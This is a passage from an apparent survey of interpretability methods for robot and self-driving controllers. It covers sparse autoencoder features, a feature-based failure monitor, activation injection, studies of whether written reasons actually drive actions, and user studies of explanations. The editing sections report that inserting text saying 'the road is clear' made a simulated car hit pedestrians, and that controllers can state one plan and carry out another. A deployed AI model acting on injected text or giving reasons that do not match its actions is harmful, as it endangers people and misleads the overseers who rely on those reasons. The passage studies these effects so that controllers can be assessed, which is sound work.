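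Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by R², the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures, but a reconstruction with a high R² can still lose information the robot needs for its task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced the activations in π0.5's action expert with reconstructions and ran the robot on LIBERO. One autoencoder first averaged the 50 tokens that represent the coming movements. Its R² was above 0.95, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The success rate was 81.3% with an autoencoder that processed each token separately.

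Averaging removes the differences between tokens, which the network uses to distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. R² probably stays high because this autoencoder only has to reconstruct the average.

Handling tokens separately does not always solve the problem. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder for a middle layer of OpenVLA had an R² of 0.999, yet the robot never completed a task when the reconstruction replaced the layer's original activations. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a tiny reconstruction error can make it choose the wrong one. These errors build up until the arm typically stalls. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, and its success stayed above 95% with reconstructions at every layer they tested.

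One workaround is to edit the features and add only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activations, which preserves whatever the autoencoder missed. In small tests by Grant and colleagues, this restored success to between 73% and 100% on three other models with averaged autoencoders. They did not try it on π0.5 with averaging. The method makes steering safer but hides how much the features leave out. An assessor should therefore ask for the success rate when the full reconstruction replaces the original activations, as well as R².

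### Names that must hold on new runs

A person who names a feature after watching a few recordings may be describing a coincidence. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, replace this judgement with a fixed rule in their system, MIND. Before looking at any activations, they list the concepts that can serve as names. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next movement, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each moment with the concepts that are true. The rule then uses two measures:

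precision = firings when the concept is true / all firings of the feature

recall = firings when the concept is true / all moments when the concept is true

A feature qualifies for a name if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it fires at least 50 times. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same thresholds on runs not used to choose it. The firings must come from at least five runs, with no more than half from any one run.

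Suppose a feature in the hospital cart fires in 100 frames, 95 of which show a nurse ahead, and the recordings contain 1,000 frames with a nurse ahead. Its precision is 0.95, so it qualifies as "nurse ahead", but its recall is only 0.095. A nurse is almost certainly ahead when the feature fires, but it misses more than 90% of the frames that show one, so we can't conclude that the corridor is empty when it is inactive.

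For OpenVLA, the held-out runs included new starting positions and a task the researchers had not used before. Some names remained accurate on both, but no names did when the researchers applied the same rule to the network's individual neurons or to features from an untrained copy of OpenVLA. On π0.5, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the raw activations.

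The researchers then clamped features for movement in OpenVLA at 1.5 times their highest recorded values. For 12 of 14 concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. Clamping other features or adding random directions had almost no effect.

In π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm in the opposite direction from the one its name describes. The feature was active when the arm was about to move in the +x direction, but clamping it reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features left the share at 48%. The researchers argue that the name is still right, because probes trained directly on the same decision also point the wrong way. The name predicts the movement, but anyone who used it to steer the robot would send the arm in the wrong direction,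 so it is worth clamping a feature before relying on its name.

### Detecting and explaining failures

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures while the robot is working. At each step, it records whether each feature is on, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched. A formula combines these numbers into a score:

score = w · z + w₀

Here z is the list of numbers, and training on successful and failed runs sets the weights w and the constant w₀. An alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

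Restricting the monitor to named features did not make it less accurate than a monitor that uses all the raw activations. Accuracy here is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On π0.5 in simulation, the named features reached 0.991 and the raw activations 0.988, which is a tie given the margins of error. At the chosen thresholds, the named features caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after the failure began, while the raw activations caught 95%, typically after 25 steps. The named features also gave false alarms on 3% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the raw activations, but with only 88 successful runs the difference is two or three runs.

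This did not hold on a real arm, where the same comparison gave 0.70 against 0.74 on one task and 0.60 against 0.61 on the other. None of these results is clearly better than guessing. Operators stopped failing runs after about two seconds, so the monitors had little data from each failure to learn from.

The advantage of named features is that they can describe what the network represented before a failure. The researchers illustrate this with an invented list of six features for picking up a bowl:

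| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The gripper is about to close although the network does not represent it as being near the bowl, which suggests that the network started the grasp too early. If the "gripper near the bowl" feature had been active while the gripper was still too far away, a wrong distance estimate would be the more likely explanation, though the two failures could look the same on video.

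In one example, OpenVLA failed to pick up a black bowl, and the alarm went off 32 steps after the failure began, at step 66. Because the score is a weighted sum, it can be broken down by concept. The inactivity of features that are normally always on accounted for 32% of the evidence, the decision to close the gripper for 30%, and a forward movement for 13%. No feature for "bowl grasped" came on at any point. A language model, given only this record and the instruction, wrote that the controller had "decided to close the gripper five times" without the gripper staying closed.

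These descriptions match the record fairly well but often get the type of failure wrong. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's statements about the grasp, the hold, the placing and the movement agreed with the record. It named the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record, partly because the list of concepts did not cover all the stages that distinguish one failure from another. The explanations also rely on features being off, which is weak evidence when a feature can be named after a concept with a recall of only 0.05. The contributions show why the alarm went off, which may differ from why the robot failed. The exact split applies only to the weighted sum, so it does not cover the 0.991 on π0.5, which came from a tree-based version of the monitor.

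### Are most features memorised?

A feature can be interpretable and still respond only to one kitchen or one recorded demonstration. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised, and call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many different runs. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a simple formula to sort the rest. For models trained on LIBERO, it is:

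P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × duration)

The function σ converts the total into a probability. "Onsets" is the average number of times the feature switches on in the runs where it appears, and "coverage" is the share of runs where it appears. By this measure, about 97% of π0.5's features were memorised after training on LIBERO and 89% after training on DROID, a collection of robot recordings with far more varied tasks. The figure for OpenVLA was 99.6%. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four measurements to help compare types of robot model.

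The formula may be too strict. It gives a feature that switches on exactly once in every run a 38% probability of being general, before accounting for the feature's strength and duration. If the feature marks an object that appears in a fifth of the runs, the probability falls to about 12%. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their formula counts some rare but general features as memorised. They recommend using the percentages mainly to compare models, and that comparison supports training on more varied data.

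The MIND researchers blame the high percentages on the method Swann and colleagues used, in which all the tokens in a frame were averaged before the autoencoders were trained, and a person named the features. They argue that training on each token separately, and testing names on new runs, reveals many general features. Grant and colleagues' results give this some support. When they averaged tokens in the early and middle layers of π0.5's vision-language part, where Swann and colleagues found their main examples, the robot never completed a task.

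However, nobody has tested this explanation directly by applying MIND's naming rule to an averaged autoencoder. MIND also uses four times as many features per activation, so averaging isn't the only difference. Its counts don't show that most features are general, either. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of 16,384 features (about 0.4%) kept a name for a state or a decision from new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general. The remaining features in MIND are not necessarily memorised, since a feature gets no name if its concept is missing from the list. The two results are compatible because general features may be a small minority, but there are enough of them to build a useful monitor.

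### Injecting one task's activations into another

Counting features does not show whether the robot is following an object or repeating a path, because an object and its usual position nearly always occur together in training. A feature for one therefore also works as a feature for the other. Grant and colleagues try to separate the two by replacing whole layers of activations.

One test of π0.5 records the activations in the last two layers of its action expert during a successful run of one task, such as putting soup in a basket. The test then gives the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every step overwrites the activations in those layers with the ones recorded at the same step. If the recorded activations represent the goal of picking up an object, the robot should look for that object or a similar one in the new scene. If they represent a path, the arm should repeat the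 old movements.

In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the old path. It completed the new task in only 2.6%. The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models, comparing the direction of the robot's movements with normal runs of both tasks. The middle column leaves out near-ties, and the last column includes them:

| Model | Followed the old task | With near-ties included |
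|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity, so only the π0.5 result is clear. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two experiments. Injecting activations into its action expert redirected the robot in 78.6% of episodes, while injecting them into its vision-language part did so in 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which layers that use information from the vision-language part alternate with layers that process the movement.

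Random activations of the same strength disrupted π0.5 but did not steer it towards the old task more often than chance. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activations equally, the robot still followed the old task in 34 of 35 episodes. With a quarter of the recorded activations, it did so in 4 of 35.

They then tried the method on a real arm that could stack blocks or put a soft toy in a bowl. When the arm was instructed to move the toy, injecting the stacking activations made it stack the blocks in all 26 trials. In the reverse test, the arm went for the toy in all 26 trials but finished moving it in only 18, because the toy was hard to grip. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

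In the final test, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and later opened it. If the position was empty, it gripped air, and if another block was there, it picked that one up. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. This suggests that the recorded activations specify positions in the workspace, since activations that represented the grey block itself would have led the arm to wherever that block was.

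But the method makes this result likely. The injection replaces the last two layers, after which almost nothing in the network can use the camera image. π0.5 also starts each movement from random numbers, and when Grant and colleagues reused those as well, the simulated network output exactly the recorded movement. They also reused the random numbers with the real arm. Replaying the recorded motor commands would also have sent the arm to the old position. Without injection, the controller reached the moved object, so it could use the camera to find it. The experiment shows what the last layers contain, but not that the robot normally ignores where objects are. Grant and colleagues also have not ruled out that the positions are relative to something in the scene, such as the table, instead of fixed in the workspace.

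Evidence from ordinary runs is therefore important. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO, π0.5's success rate fell from over 90% to between 8% and 38%. On one task, it failed on all 25 layouts in one group but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. Changing the object named in the instruction had no clear effect on where the arm ended up. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. These results fit the idea that π0.5 has learned paths for familiar layouts, but they could have other causes, such as poor recognition of objects in unfamiliar places.

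Although the robot often acted on the scene instead of the instruction, the instruction reaches the network. A probe identified the type of instruction from π0.5's activations with over 99% accuracy. To find out where the goal takes effect, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to an early layer of the vision-language part. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. Similar edits worked on three of the other four models. The researchers calculated each edit from runs with the correct instruction in the same scene, and did not test whether an edit could override a conflicting instruction.

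They suggest using this division to diagnose failures. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert. If it never commits to a movement, the fault is more likely in the vision-language part. For a hospital cart of this design, an assessor could add the direction for "bed by the door" while the patient by the window is calling. If the cart went to that bed, the assessor would know where in the network to look for the choice of bed. The assessor would then find out whether the lamp or the daylight normally sets that direction.

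## Controllers that state their reasons in words

Probes and sparse autoencoders require a specialist to interpret activations. Some recent controllers instead write a plan or reason before they move, in ordinary language that anyone can read. A hospital cart might write, "The lamp over bed 3 is lit, so I will turn left." An assessor can easily check whether the lamp is lit and whether the cart turns left, but would find it much harder to tell whether the cart would have turned left even if it had written something else.

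### A robot arm that writes a plan

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write six things before each movement. For a robot putting a carrot in a red bowl, they might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go |
| Subtask | The carrot is in the gripper, so go to the bowl |
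| Move | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image |
| Objects | The name of each object and a box around it |

The original OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per movement. The new version outputs about 350, of which the last seven encode the movement and the rest are text. Each token depends on the image, the instruction and all earlier tokens, so the movement is computed from the image as well as the text.

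The training data were 60,000 demonstrations without any written reasons. Zawalski and colleagues added the reasons automatically:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene.
2. An object detector draws boxes around the objects mentioned in the description or the instruction.
3. A program converts the arm's recorded motion over the next four steps into a phrase such as "move left".
4. Other image models locate the gripper.
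5. A language model receives the instruction, the description and the movement phrases. It writes the plan, the current subtask and a short reason for each movement.

The language model therefore infers the reasons from what the robot did. In the hospital, it would probably attribute every turn to the lamp, because the lamp is the sensible reason to turn. The cart would then learn to give the lamp as its reason even if it had learned to steer by daylight.

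The text did make the robot more capable. In 314 real-world trials per method, success rose from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with a new one. A version that wrote only about subtasks, without locating anything in the image, reached 48% with each view.

Zawalski and colleagues also let a person interrupt the robot once per trial with a comment such as "the cup is tall". A language model rewrote the robot's text to fit the comment, and the robot used the new text for five steps. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%, so rewriting the text can change what the robot does. The text can also help explain failures, as when the robot labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and reached for it. But Zawalski and colleagues warn that the robot could write one plan and carry out another.

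Writing out its reasons slows the robot down, so it usually updates part of the text only every five steps. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) proposes reasoning only when a task seems complex, which would leave an assessor with no text for the other tasks.

### A car that gives a reason for its path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a driving model that writes one sentence stating a decision and the reason for it, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing, and then plans a path.

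The controller's training labels are designed so that the reasons don't mention events the driver had not yet seen. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a decision and lists what could affect it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and writes a reason using only the factors already listed. A language model labels most of the data in a similar way, and people write or check about a tenth of the labels. The reasons are still an observer's interpretation.

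The model works in two stages:

reason ~ p(reason | images, past motion)

path ~ p(path | reason, images, past motion)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws its output from the probabilities on the right. In the second stage, the model's action expert uses the activations from the images and the written reason to generate 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second. The images appear in both lines, so the path can depend on them without depending on the reason.

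In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that only planned paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. Further training with reinforcement learning rewarded good reasons, good paths and agreement between them, and raised measured agreement by 37%.

Better driving does not prove that the car uses its reasons, because learning to write them could improve the network even if the words have no effect on its driving afterwards. Similarly, the robot that had learned to predict video controlled its arm equally well without generating it. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) proposes that driving models of this kind rely mainly on the car's own speed and recent motion, and largely ignore the cameras and the written reasoning.

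### Editing the car's reasons

The direct test is to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the path changes. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that the path should change predictably and that irrelevant edits should have little effect.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in a driving simulator on ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. As a check, they first replaced each model's text with an identical copy, which changed nothing.

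ORION's text usually agreed with its driving. At low speeds, the car's action was consistent with 96.5% of the texts that called for acceleration. But the meaning of the text contributed little to this agreement. When the researchers inserted a text that had originally come with braking, the distance the car planned to travel in three seconds fell by an average of 0.437 metres. It fell by 0.429 metres when they shuffled the words of that text, and by 0.846 metres when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over. The text and the driving apparently agree because both depend on the same images.

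Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its text and driving often disagreed, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the text affected the path. On an empty road, a sentence about a car ahead shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.391 metres, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 metres. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the sentence about a car ahead, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would have been without it.

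The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road while inserting text that said the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may have made the text more influential than it would be on real roads.

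Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They measured the average distance d between the original path and the path after an edit, and subtracted the effect of merely rewording the text:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(reworded text)

The table gives Δ in metres for three edits. For scale, the last column gives the average distance the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. AutoVLA is another driving model that writes its reasoning.

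| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA respond more when their text is removed than when its meaning is changed. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to the meaning, but Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, and changing the stated decision still moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than rewording it did, which is enough to matter on a road.

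Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its planned path no more than rewording the text did. A wrong reason can divert the car, but the car plans much the same path without a stated reason, so the text is a poor account of why the car chose that path.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA on one dataset, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, about the rate expected by chance. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's text and path agree, because its training labels include a "nudge", a brief shift to one side before returning. A car could nudge left as stated and still end up slightly to the right.

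In another test, they edited the camera images to erase the object named in the reason. The new reason never described the missing object as present, but the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, erasing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo 1.5's reason from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, but they tested only one scene. The larger experiments suggest that the model's text does affect its path, though the effect varies with the scene and how the text is edited.

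### Editing the robot's reasons

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot controller that writes its reasoning before every ten steps of movement. They used ten LIBERO tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the image does not reveal which task the robot should do. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 trials of each combination:

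| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last row, only the reasoning names the right goal, so the improvement of 47.8 points over the third row must depend on the text. Success rose on all ten tasks. But overall success remained 38 points below normal. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, so less of the information about the goal passes through the text than they expected. In the three other sets of LIBERO tasks, where the scene gives more clues to the goal, wrong names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

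*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the text had much less influence on the same controller. In 100 simulated trials, the controller succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance. Editing the text often changed the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the new words called for.

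After the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and stayed still the rest of the time. Staying still may be harmless, since the robot can write about a grasp long before it reaches the object. The opposite movements are less likely to be harmless. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

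The two studies are compatible if the controller uses object names in the text to identify its goal but is largely unaffected by statements about what the gripper is doing. An assessor would then have to test each kind of statement separately.

### Checking and correcting the text automatically

Text is easy to check at scale. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate network, TRUST, to estimate the probability that a controller's reasoning will turn out to be correct. TRUST uses the camera images and the words written so far, but not the controller's activations. It learned from about 49,000 driving texts that a vision-language model had labelled as correct or incorrect.

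When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (g − average g))

Here g is TRUST's score for the text if the controller adds that token, and β sets how strongly TRUST intervenes. Suppose the cart has a 70% chance of writing that a passage is "clear" and a 30% chance of writing that it is "blocked". If "blocked" scores 0.1 above the average and "clear" scores 0.1 below it, β = 15, the setting used for driving, raises the probability of "blocked" to about 90%.

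TRUST matched the vision-language judge on 88.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts, and its corrections raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers chose these drives because the uncorrected car had strayed far from the human driver's path, so some of the improvement in its path may be due to chance. This is less of a concern for collisions because they were no more common in these drives than in the full set. Across all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was small enough to be due to chance.

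TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task success hardly changed (78.9% before, 78.3% after), so an assessor who checked only the text would have missed that the robot was no better at its tasks.

### Tying the words to the action

Developers can reward a controller for acting as it writes. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) has the model fill in fixed fields, so that a program can check whether they fit the final decision. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, trained a critic network to make five checks on a driving model:

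- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The description supports the reason.
- The reason supports the decision.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path fits the reason.

A text counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Training with the critic's scores and path accuracy as rewards raised the share of consistent texts from 27.7% to 61.4% on roads in a country absent from the training data. Rewarding only path accuracy raised it to 43.4%. The version trained with the critic's scores planned slightly less accurate paths, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

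Foutter and colleagues prove that if the text fully determines the action, a perfect judge will find the two consistent. But consistency doesn't show that the text determined the action, since a network can choose its path from the images and then write a matching reason, much as ORION seems to. They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two scenes, which is weak evidence that consistency training helps in emergencies.

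Another option is to enforce agreement between the written plan and the robot's actions while the robot works. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that imitation training never explicitly rewards a robot for following its plan. Its method considers several possible movements and selects one whose outcome fits the plan. This makes the plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, but a wrong plan would also more reliably lead to a wrong action.

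Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If a car's actions depend on the reasons its controller writes, a false statement that the road is clear can cause a crash. If they don't, mistakes in the text can't affect the driving, but the explanations are unreliable. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026) reports that writing reasons before acting can make stronger models worse, and examines whether a controller could explain itself without its actions depending on the text. In a safety assessment, such an explanation would need the same scrutiny as one from an outside observer.

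Before relying on the cart's stated reasons, an assessor could change "bed 3" to "bed 5" in its text and see whether the cart changes course. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference, and shuffling its words should steer the cart less reliably than the clear instruction does. Even if the cart passes these tests, daylight could trigger the sentence about the lamp, just as it can wrongly trigger a concept detector. The assessor would also have to vary the lamp and the daylight separately, and check both what the cart writes and where it goes.

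## Whether people judge controllers better with these disclosures

An explanation can match a controller exactly and still mislead people about what the controller will do. Researchers can test for this by explaining controllers whose goals or faults they already know and checking what people conclude, but they seldom do. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a study with people. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that such studies commonly ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Because these ratings measure opinions, Gyevnar and Towers recommend questions with right and wrong answers.

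### Naming the goal

In Towers and colleagues' own study, 100 people saw moments from Ms. Pac-Man games and tried to name the controller's goal. The researchers had trained four controllers with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Each participant answered four questions with each of these explanations:

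- a video of what the controller did in a similar situation during training
- a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, in words and as a graph
- a sentence stating its next action
- an attribution map, made with SARFA, of what most influenced that action

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last two columns of the table cover answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

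| Explanation | Right goal | Answers given confidently | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Attribution map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The result for the reward forecasts depends largely on one goal. People were right 50.5% of the time about the controller that was trying to lose a life, but averaged about 30% on the other three. Only that controller had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. To tell the others apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

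With the attribution maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the controller's goal was to lose a life, people most often answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from the parts the network uses. If so, a map can lead different readers to the same wrong conclusion.

When people saw only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the right answer about 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe a controller has a sensible goal. An assessor with the same preference would be slow to suspect goal misgeneralisation.

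The videos worked best, but only 11 of the 100 participants got all four video questions right. Nobody watched ordinary gameplay for comparison, so the study does not show whether matching the video to the situation helped.

People were also overconfident. They were confident in about half of their answers on the attribution maps, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. With the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Participants rated the next action almost as highly as the videos for helping them understand the goal (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although they were far less accurate with it. Developers therefore could not rely on such ratings to tell which explanations are useful.

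### Approving a set of rules

An assessor must decide whether a system is acceptable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a decision of this kind at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its 62 participants considered a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, written in signal temporal logic, that restricted the blue team's plans. In the same logic, a rule for the hospital cart might require it to reach bed 3 within 60 seconds and always stay two metres away from people.

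Participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plans follow the rules and lose.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time (with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

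Participants erred towards approval. They were usually right when the rules were valid, but usually wrong when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. The question required them to check that no permitted plan could lose, as Z3 did when it searched for a losing game of Pong. Wrongly approving the rules is the more dangerous error for an assessor, because it lets an unsafe system through.

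Siu and colleagues showed the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. This counts against the claim that trees and formal rules are inherently readable. However, the study does not show that people cannot follow a tree, because tracing one situation to one action is much easier than checking every plan that a set of rules permits.

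Here too, participants were on average almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Finding what is wrong

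The most encouraging result comes from Singh and colleagues, who asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants chose the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four still images of the robot. A group of 37 participants also saw, for each still image, a generated picture of the scene the robot would have needed to act correctly.

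| What the researchers changed | With generated scenes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The generated scenes helped a lot, and people who saw them took no longer to answer. But several features of the study made the faults easier to find than they would be in an assessment. Participants knew something had gone wrong, and the right answer was always on the list. The researchers had also deliberately trained the robots in a kitchen that never changed, and made sure one of the images showed the moment the robot left its best route.

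The last scenario should interest an assessor most, because a robot that fails when an irrelevant object is missing has learned to depend on that object, much as the cart may depend on daylight. Nearly three-quarters of participants missed this even with the generated scenes.

Participants who saw the scenes also reported more trust, although the robot had performed badly in every scenario. They may have been rating the explanations as much as the robot. Still, a disclosure that helps people find faults could also make them more willing to accept the controller.

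Greydanus and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help non-experts notice a shortcut. Participants watched two controllers play Breakout, one of which relied on pixels the researchers had added to the screen. Without maps, 67.7% thought this controller relied mainly on the ball. With maps, 67.7% identified the added pixels, and 58.1% correctly judged the other controller to be more robust. A map that highlighted the added pixels was obviously suspicious because they were not part of the game. Highlighting a normal game object, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, would not give viewers the same reason for concern.

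People sometimes notice a fault without being asked to look for one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a controller steered a tank that had to attack one of four objects at each step. Some participants saw bars showing how much reward the controller expected from each source. The bars often predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when the tank was about to attack an enemy. The controller had learned to predict these penalties during training, when it made random moves that sometimes hit its own side, and it kept predicting them after the random moves stopped.

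Only 8 of the 124 participants pointed out this error, and all 8 had seen the reward bars, which made the error visible. About half of the participants had seen the bars, so roughly one in eight of those people pointed it out.

### Describing a controller and predicting its actions

Anderson and colleagues mainly tested whether reward bars and attribution maps help people describe the controller and predict its choices. Their participants had no training in AI and were mostly students of engineering and science. Each saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the tank would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation they had been assigned. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, participants described how the controller worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

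People who saw both reward bars and maps described the controller significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars helped people understand that the controller was maximising its score. People who saw the maps were more likely to mention that the controller behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed.

No group's predictions improved over the session. When the tank chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than chance. At one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. That choice depended on the tank's own health, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the maps to see how much this mattered.

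More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both displays were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Someone without explanations could reason that the tank attacks the weakest enemy, which was sometimes enough to predict its choice. An assessor who received every disclosure covered so far could be similarly overloaded.

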